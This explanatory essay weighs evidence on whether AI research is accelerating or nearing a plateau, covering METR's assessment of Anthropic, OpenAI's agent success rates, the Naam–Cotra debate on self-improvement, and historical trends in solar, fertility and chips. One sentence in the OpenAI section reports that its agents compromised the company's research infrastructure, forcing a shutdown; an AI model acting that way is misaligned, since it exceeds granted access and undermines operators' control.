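The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued in November 2026 that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They also estimated an economic model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noah Smith summarises their work in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

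OpenAI's accounts support the same conclusion. If its spending on research compute rose from $5 billion to $9 billion while the best score on Epoch's index kept rising by roughly 14 points a year, the cost of each point rose by about 80%. This is only a rough check, because it compares one company's costs with the best result from any company.

Rising cost alone is weak evidence that a plateau is close. Under the formula S = a + b·ln C, each equal gain in S costs several times as much as the last. Costs were already rising this way in 2020, when GPT-3 came out, and have kept rising through the years of rapid progress since.

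Whether AI progress is getting more expensive depends on the unit used to measure it. A gain of 14 index points a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows sevenfold. If spending grows 2.5-fold in the same year, each index point costs more than it did the year before, but an additional hour of horizon costs only about a third as much. Garicano and Imas's finding therefore doesn't show that AI is becoming a worse investment, because buyers might value the extra hours far more than the points. They might also not value the hours much, if most of the jobs they need done call for judgement that the models still lack. Whichever unit is used, the total amount that someone has to pay is growing.

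Computer chips show that progress can stay exponential for decades even as each doubling requires more researchers. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* notes that chip density grew by about 35% a year for 50 years. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The comparison is less comforting on speed. Chipmakers took about four decades to increase their effort 18-fold, while AI investment growing 2.5-fold a year would do so in a little over three years. An economy can absorb the slower increase without much strain, but the faster one soon requires the sums in the table above.

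Economists also disagree about whether ideas in general have become harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Fort and coauthors that used more than four decades of data on US businesses and found that firms get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research than they used to. But the study counts results such as patents, which may be easier to produce while adding less to growth. Bloom and colleagues instead measure how much research it takes to keep a growth rate constant. That is the more relevant measure for AI, so the finding by Fort and coauthors is only a weak objection to Garicano and Imas.

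Progress can also speed up while each improvement takes more effort. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), this happens when the added difficulty is smaller than the gains from having more people work in parallel and share methods, which saves them from repeating each other's work. AI systems that do research could add to these gains. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, both calculate that the feedback from AI improving AI is still too weak to sustain itself, though Wu finds that it appears to be strengthening.

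Watching spending growth and capability gains together would be more informative. If investment stopped growing and the index gained 9 points a year instead of 14, that would roughly match the earlier table's prediction. The methods would therefore be working as well as before, and new money could speed up progress again. If investment kept growing 2.5-fold and the gain still fell to 9 points, either b would have shrunk or algorithms would be improving more slowly. That would be a much more worrying sign of a technical ceiling, because more money would no longer fix it.

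## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI tools that speed up research could offset its rising cost, and this effect should appear first inside the companies that build the models. In the autumn of 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI and Google published records of how often their agents succeed at real research tasks. Some forecasters concluded that AI has begun to accelerate its own development dramatically, while others concluded that agents are much weaker at real work than benchmarks imply.

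### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, the staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, and records of how much code teams wrote and how much they spent running agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

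In the main published measurement, Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Across that interval, a year of progress at the new pace equals 18 to 34 months at the old pace.

The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. The released models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three newer models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

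METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is a judgement based on all the evidence, including some that isn't public, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most people on the project agreed with the estimate, though they still had considerable disagreements. The index result is part of the evidence for this estimate, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

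Both figures could be too high. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to METR's list of limitations (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the index would have sped up 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold. *The Real World vs the Graphs* similarly objects that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors. The index also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

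### How much of it came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Imas and Garicano, by contrast, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

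If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

This makes Anthropic's statements easier to reconcile with METR's. In August, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI (Benzinga, 2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still did not claim a doubling and estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold, according to thezvi. A factor of 1.7 fits both statements. METR compared the present pace with an earlier one, while Anthropic's August statement compared research with and without AI.

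METR thinks Anthropic was too cautious. After reading a private version of the August report, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had lowered its confidence in August because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Just before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Anthropic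 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position on the threshold.

### Surveys and lines of code

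Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

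Even if the answers were accurate, the company would not do research 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest unchanged. The speedup of the whole is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With k = 12 and s = 0.5, the overall speedup is about 1.8. An employee who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish and for colleagues to make decisions. For the overall speedup to reach 12, AI would have to make the experiments and decisions faster too.

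Code output is easier to measure than productivity but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

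### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, but they can't examine the reasons for it. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

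Anthropic also redacted much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether a plateau is coming. METR found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is evidence against an imminent plateau at Anthropic, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

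METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. This independence is a reason to trust the report more than a company's own statement. But publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, because it often had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

### Agents at work in OpenAI and Google

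OpenAI's data come instead from the real work its researchers give coding agents every day. The company estimates afterwards how much of it succeeded.

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify these sessions. It grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, and judged success only where it could find a ground-truth outcome. OpenAI left out uncertain cases and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

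OpenAI's tasks are more realistic than METR's fixed suite for testing agents, but they change from month to month, and nobody measures how long the same work takes a person. The tasks must also have a clear outcome, which probably excludes some of the messiest research because vague requests are harder to score.

The November update, whose first and last figures already appeared in the comparison with METR's trend, covers two ranges of task length.

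| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them. iXBT also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which models train or take tests. The rate for writing the code that serves models to users was 25%.

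The use of agents grew much faster than their success rates. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, compared with about $600 in mid-August. Agents' combined running time rose from about 4 hours per researcher per day to about 46. Yet OpenAI's internal capability index has risen only slightly faster since August 2025 than Epoch's has since late 2024. This suggests that extra agent work brings strongly diminishing returns, though there is also a delay, since research that agents helped with in October can't have improved models that finished training in the summer.

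People still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers in post-training and safety credited humans with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with important insights.

Google DeepMind published a chart very similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it shows a level of performance but not a growth rate.

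### Naam's sixteen minutes

In November, Ramez Naam used both companies' data to estimate the length of the real research tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. Estimates that convert capability index scores into METR's time horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can complete by a factor of more than 100.

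Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. If that continues, the gap between benchmarks and real work will keep widening.

The second claim matters more for whether AI is approaching a plateau. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, a constant gap would put real work only 20 months behind benchmarks. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly overcomes such gaps.

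Part of the gap comes from differences in how OpenAI and METR measure time. OpenAI's researchers are specialists, and if they are ten times faster than the people METR times, that alone would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, which is about seven months of progress. The benchmark figure is also a projection. It is almost nine hours (33 times 16 minutes), while the 80% horizon that Naam gives for Mythos Preview, from METR's chart, is four hours.

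We can roughly check the growth claim using OpenAI's four published success rates. METR's formula for time horizons has two unknowns: the 50% horizon and β, which measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. We can solve for both if we assume that tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively, the geometric midpoints of those ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
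|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's description of slow growth and the optimists' description of fast growth can therefore both be accurate for the same records. Agents became much better at long tasks, which raised the 50% horizon, but the success curve also became flatter, so the 80% horizon hardly moved.

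This estimate of the 80% horizon is fragile, however. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give 36 minutes, so a worse record would have more than doubled the estimate. METR found the same oddity with Claude Opus 4.6. The calculation also extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Naam's estimate should be more reliable because it uses OpenAI's charts, which cover more task lengths. But an 80% horizon is still more sensitive to the shape of the curve than a 50% horizon.

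### Vague tasks and human help

Faulty tasks can lower the 80% horizon drastically. Suppose a fixed share of tasks at every length fail no matter how good the agent is, because the request is ambiguous or a tool is broken. The next table shows how this changes the measured horizons when β is 1.

| Share of tasks that always fail | Measured 50% horizon as a share of the true one | Measured 80% horizon as a share of the true one |
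|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 15% | 70% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 0% |

If one task in five is impossible, no agent can exceed 80% success, even on tasks that take a minute. Naam adjusted for this and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But nobody outside OpenAI can count its impossible tasks, and when their share is near 20%, a small error in the count has a huge effect.

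Faulty tasks could explain Naam's second finding only if their share is rising, because a constant share would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer, higher-level work, and such requests are probably vaguer. If employees keep giving agents harder problems of the same nominal length, success rates will understate how much the agents have improved.

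The mix of tasks could also have the opposite effect. If half of all tasks involved monitoring training runs, with 79% success, and half involved writing serving code, with 25%, the average would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the average would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable increases in monitoring and technical help, the two types of work its agents do best. The company warns that changes in delegation may explain some of the gain, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger.

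In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. METR's benchmark agents get no such help, so counting these tasks as full successes would overstate what OpenAI's agents can do alone, which supports Naam. The November figures describe tasks that agents completed without help, and OpenAI had also updated its method, so joining the two series into one trend would be a mistake.

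However, few managers would count it as a failure when an employee asks what an unclear assignment means. An intervention reveals a weakness in the agent only if the person was fixing its work rather than clarifying the request.

The period from June to October is also too short and too disrupted to establish a slowdown. METR's trend of one doubling every four months implies only one doubling in that time, which a change in the task mix could easily hide. In July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service with many restrictions. Teams had to change how they worked, which may have affected the tasks they delegated and how often agents completed them.

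There is independent evidence that agents lack important research skills. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. When criticised, they added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both stopped after spending less than half of their budget for AI use.

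Two cases are too few to measure a rate of progress, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But these failures would not show up on an automatically scored benchmark, so they make it more plausible that Naam has identified a real gap.

### A loop that may be too weak

Naam's September essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of research. He accepts that this feedback has begun but estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

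A simple model shows what that means. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement g times as large, which leads to another g² times as large, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

At g = 1, each round of improvement is as large as the last, so the process sustains itself. If today's feedback is five to ten times too weak for that, g is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total improvement is 1.11 to 1.25 times the original. This feedback would help, but people would still need to supply the rest of the progress through more compute, more staff and new ideas.

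Naam argues for a low estimate because real research is harder than benchmarks, large increases in AI use bring much smaller gains in results, and each further step takes more resources, since the easier improvements come first. He admits that he may be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, writes in his introduction that the case necessarily rests on many assumptions, and he calls himself agnostic. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become superhuman in most respects soon even without runaway growth. In the model above, AI keeps improving 11 to 25% faster than its other inputs alone would allow, so a weak feedback loop does not mean a plateau.

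### Cotra's case for compounding

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, draws the opposite conclusion from METR's assessment, although she neither worked on it nor saw the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two.

She starts from effective compute. If training compute contributes c to its yearly growth rate and better algorithms contribute a, the total is a + c. To double the total while c stays the same, algorithms have to contribute 2(a + c) − c, or 2a + c. Their growth must therefore speed up by a factor of

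2 + c/a

This is 3 if compute and algorithms contributed equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Next she considers how researchers find better algorithms. They need ideas and compute for experiments to test them. In the simplest version of a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas production function, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With the same compute, two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labour.

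Cotra then accounts for how faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so that AI has to make researchers more and more productive just to keep progress at twice its old pace. She therefore estimates that AI now makes researchers perhaps ten times as productive, meaning that they can think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast. She notes that this is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition of productivity and considers even a fourfold gain at Anthropic in the spring very unlikely.

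The tenfold figure depends heavily on how important labour is in the model. For algorithmic progress to speed up 2.5-fold, researchers must become 6.3 times as productive if labour has an exponent of 0.5, 3.7 times if it is 0.7, and 21 times if it is 0.3. The agreement with the employees' answers is weak support because METR considers those answers very weak evidence.

The model also assumes that more labour can always make up for limited compute. If researchers can't learn anything new until an experiment finishes, working ten times as fast won't help them while they wait. METR tentatively found no sign of such a bottleneck, which supports Cotra's view.

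Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, with better models further speeding up the researchers who build the next ones, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

How quickly the speedup would compound depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. Anthropic has made roughly two years' worth of progress, at its old pace, in the year since its progress sped up. The next table shows a simplified calculation, separate from Cotra's model. It starts at twice the old pace and assumes that the next doubling takes two more years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. In the three scenarios, each later doubling takes the same amount of progress as the one before, twice as much, or three times as much.

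| Progress needed for each further doubling of pace | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Doubles each time | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Triples each time | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings happen within two years, as in Solomonoff's model. In the second, the pace doubles every year. In the third, progress keeps accelerating, but each doubling of the pace takes longer than the one before. All three rows start from the same present pace and predict the same progress in the first year, so we can't use METR's estimate of the present pace to tell which is most realistic.

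The published index result is also weaker evidence for compounding than for acceleration, because it compares only average growth before and after October 2025. Compounding would make the slope keep rising after that date, and a single ratio can't show whether it did. METR believes other causes mattered more at first and AI's contribution has grown, so AI may so far have replaced a fading source of acceleration instead of adding to it. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which would support Cotra, but the public can't judge how strong those signs are.

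### How unreliable agents can speed up research

Naam's short horizons and METR's twofold acceleration seem to conflict, but agents can save researchers a lot of time long before they become reliable.

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task alone. On average the researcher spends

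20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes

instead of 180, a speedup of 1.5. With the 23% success rate of March, the speedup would be only 1.1. An agent that still fails more than half the time can therefore make this work about 50% faster, even though its 80% horizon may be a few minutes.

The benefit depends on how quickly a researcher can check the agent's work. If the check takes an hour, the speedup at 46% falls to 1.15. Some checks will take that long, because TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. But when an agent monitors a training run, a researcher may see at once whether the agent was right.

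Anthropic's employees told METR that most of the acceleration comes from this kind of assistance and little from agents working independently. Public records from OpenAI also show large gains for people who work with AI. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours. The estimates come from AI models, and some of the code may be of little value, but no one could produce that much in a day without AI.

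Naam and Cotra both accept that AI already speeds up AI research and that the easiest improvements come first. Naam doubts that AI's gains on checkable tasks carry over to choosing research directions and judging results, and he expects the rising difficulty of finding improvements to outweigh the speedup from AI. Cotra takes METR's evidence to mean that the speedup is already large enough to double the pace of progress, and thinks it will probably grow as models improve.

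More frequent figures from the same companies would help decide between them. If Anthropic's index keeps getting steeper while compute grows at its old rate, Naam's estimate of the feedback will look too low. If the slope stays at 1.9 times its earlier value while the models do more of the research, the added effort will only be keeping pace with the added difficulty. OpenAI could also give each new agent the same sample of old research tasks, with the same instructions and no human help, so that changes in what people ask for could not affect the success rate.

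## Comparisons with other technologies and base rates

Until such figures are available, forecasters can ask how long comparable trends have lasted. The blogger Scott Alexander did so in a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, replying to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. Alexander agrees that it does, but without a date for the turn, this fact can't show that AI will stay below any particular level.

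He gives three examples of experts who predicted too early that a trend would level off: UN projections of birth rates, official projections of solar power, and the Wharton fit to METR's time horizons. The first two have much longer records than anything in AI, and both are less one-sided than his essay suggests.

### Solar power

The solar example comes from a chart that the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has updated for years. It compares the solar capacity added worldwide each year with the International Energy Agency's (IEA) projections in its annual World Energy Outlook. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017), Hoekstra says that every Outlook since 2002 had assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract". The 2018 edition again projected that yearly additions would decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus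 the reality of solar PV* (2018). Additions were then about 100 gigawatts a year, and by 2025 they were more than six times as large.

In *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, Creutzig (2017) reports that the IEA predicted solar capacity would grow 16 to 32% a year from 1998 to 2010, but it grew 38% a year on average. Over ten years, capacity grows about 6-fold at 19% a year and 25-fold at 38%. Even Greenpeace's scenarios were too low, so hostility to solar power can't fully explain the underestimates. Creutzig blames models that reduced climate policy to a single carbon price, ignored people who would pay extra for panels on their own roofs, and underestimated how quickly costs would fall.

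The IEA's main projection was a scenario rather than a forecast. It assumed that governments would keep renewing their existing policies, as Jonathan Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. But he finds the result inconsistent even on that assumption. Panel costs have fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world had about 500 GW in 2018 and added 100 GW a year for two decades, cumulative production would double 2.3 times and costs would fall by about 45%. It is hard to see why annual sales would stay flat while panels became that much cheaper.

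Alexander writes that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. The following figures, from SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) and RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*, show that this had stopped being true before his essay appeared.

| Year | Capacity added | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 452 GW | +85% |
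| 2024 | 595 GW | +32% |
| 2025 | 664 GW | +12% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 612 GW | −8% |

Later estimates for 2026 are lower still. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports the research firm's estimate. The main reason, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026), is that China replaced fixed prices for solar electricity with compulsory auctions, and its new installations fell by 55% in the first nine months of the year.

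Some analysts predicted the dip because they knew about the policy. In December 2025, BloombergNEF's Jenny Chase said that China could not keep up its pace, so the world market would probably flatten or shrink (pv magazine, *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools*, 2025). Her firm forecast a decline of 1% and now expects 11%. Early in 2025, it had still forecast 753 GW for 2026.

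In its 2025 Outlook, the IEA again projected flat solar additions, averaging 540 GW a year until 2035 under current policies, according to pv magazine's *IEA warns global solar growth may plateau at 540 GW annually* (2025). After more than 20 years of such projections, this one may be about right for a year or two. The world had about 3,000 GW of solar capacity when annual additions peaked. If that was the inflection point of a logistic curve, the ceiling is about twice that, near 6,000 GW. SolarPower Europe instead expects additions to recover from 2027 and total capacity to pass 6,000 GW by 2030, which would make 2026 a temporary plateau. Even in 2026, total capacity is growing by about a fifth.

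### Birth rates

UN projections of birth rates have the shape Alexander describes. South Korea's rate is about 0.7 children per woman, and the UN expects it to rebound, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink*. Inside Story adds that the UN has assumed that rates will rise for the rest of the century in the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Germany.

The US Census Bureau also used to expect South Korea's fertility rate to recover, based on theories about stationary populations, whose size stays constant. In its update, the Census Bureau (2024) estimated the rate at 0.68, down 43% from 1.2 ten years earlier. It saw no evidence of a rebound, so it stopped assuming one and held the rate constant in its projections.

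South Korea's statistics office later reported that the fertility rate rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024, the first rise in nine years. One small rise doesn't establish a recovery, but it unluckily came in the same year that the Bureau gave up forecasting an upturn.

Continuing the trend would have raised a different problem, because the forecast depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. A straight line through the Bureau's figures for 2014 and 2024 reaches zero in 2037, when no South Korean woman would have a child. A constant percentage decline, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, gives 0.39 children per woman in 2034 and never reaches zero.

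### Airspeed and clock speed

Alexander offers the airspeed record as a trend that did flatten. He describes three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. A better engine then replaced each one except the last. The first official record, in 1906, was 41 km/h, and the American spy plane SR-71 Blackbird set the current one, about 3,530 km/h, in July 1976. The record doubled every 11 years on average for 70 years and has not risen in the 50 years since.

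Alexander attributes the end of the trend in aircraft speed records partly to the limits of the engines and partly to a lack of economic and political will, which seems the more important reason. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at about 7,270 km/h in 1967, though it didn't qualify for the record because a bomber carried it into the air. Engineers could build faster aircraft, but hardly anyone wanted to pay for them. A trend can therefore end far below any physical ceiling, and new generations of technology can stop arriving even after several in a row.

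Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, flattened around 2005 for physical reasons, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing.

| Processor | Clock speed | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 (1971) | 0.74 MHz | 2,300 |
| Intel Pentium 4 (2004) | 3,800 MHz | 125 million |
| Apple M2 Max (2023) | about 3,700 MHz | 67 billion |

Processor clock speed doubled every 2.7 years until 2004. At that pace, it would have passed 600,000 MHz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips reached only about 6,000 MHz. Transistor counts doubled about every two years both before and after 2004.

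The power that a transistor uses is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. When engineers shrank every dimension by a factor k, they could also divide C and V by k and multiply f by k. Each transistor then used 1/k² as much power, and k² times as many fitted into the same area, so the chip ran faster without getting hotter. Eventually they could not lower the voltage any further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. With V fixed, the same step leaves the power per transistor unchanged and multiplies the heat per unit of area by k². Manufacturers therefore held clock speeds nearly constant and spent the extra transistors on more processor cores, which work side by side.

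Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned in 2001 that if the existing trend continued, chips would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005. This was a good forecast of a plateau because it gave a cause, a quantity and a date.

Whether computing had slowed down depended on the program. Software that must run one step at a time gained much less from new chips than before, while work that can be split into many parallel parts, such as training neural networks, kept speeding up. Someone who measured computing by clock speed would have correctly seen that clock speed had permanently plateaued, but would have badly misjudged what computers would soon be able to do. People could make the same mistake with AI if they measure progress by the size of the largest pretraining run.

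### Fifty-three technologies

Individual cases are weak evidence because people choose them after they know how the trend turned out. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolation on many technologies at once. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they made forecasts from past dates, using only the previous six years of data and extending the average yearly change by up to 20 years. They then compared the 6,391 forecasts with what had happened.

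Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost falls by an average percentage, and a random shock pushes it off course. The shocks don't cancel out, because next year's change starts from wherever the last shock left the cost. If K is the typical size of a shock, m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

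K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from an error in the estimated slope, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. Solar modules had a K of 0.15 and became about 10% cheaper each year, which gives the following errors.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 33 yearly changes |
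|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 20 | 7.4-fold | 4.5-fold | 2.3-fold |

For most of the first decade, a forecast based on only five changes has a typical error nearly as large as the predicted fall. A longer record reduces the error, especially for distant forecasts.

The actual forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were somewhat larger throughout because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The data included trend breaks, but these were too small or too rare to make the forecasts useless. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long range, though Farmer and Lafond detected no such bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. For technologies that are already improving, then, the trend is more likely to continue than to break, but forecast errors grow quickly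 with time.

Farmer and Lafond's sample of technologies probably favours the continuation of trends too strongly. They dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that improved for some years and then got worse could have failed their test, and its broken trend would then be missing from the results.

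AI is also outside the range of their data. The fastest-improving technology in the set was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell 57% (2.3-fold) a year. METR's time horizons have grown more than threefold a year even on the slowest estimate, although hours of work and dollars are not comparable units. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. If that relation held for the slowest of METR's trends, the typical forecast error after one year would already be nearly threefold.

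*How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* compared forecasts based on cumulative production, a possible cause of progress, with forecasts based on time alone. In the vast majority of cases, both kinds of forecast were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated solar deployment, but they had not tested this extrapolation in the same way. They noted that the trend could take solar power to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, while an optimistic IEA scenario had solar generating 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2025, solar met about 9% of electricity demand, according to RenewEconomy. Electricity is only about a fifth of energy use, so that is roughly 2% of the total. The IEA's scenario now looks too cautious, but the extrapolation will be wrong by far more.

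### Lindy's law

Alexander says the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it. For a trend nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from one assumption, which is that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. Let L be its total length and T its age today. The fraction that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is greater than T + t, which means that T/L is less than T/(T + t). The chance of that is T/(T + t), so the chance that the trend ends within t years is

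1 − T/(T + t)

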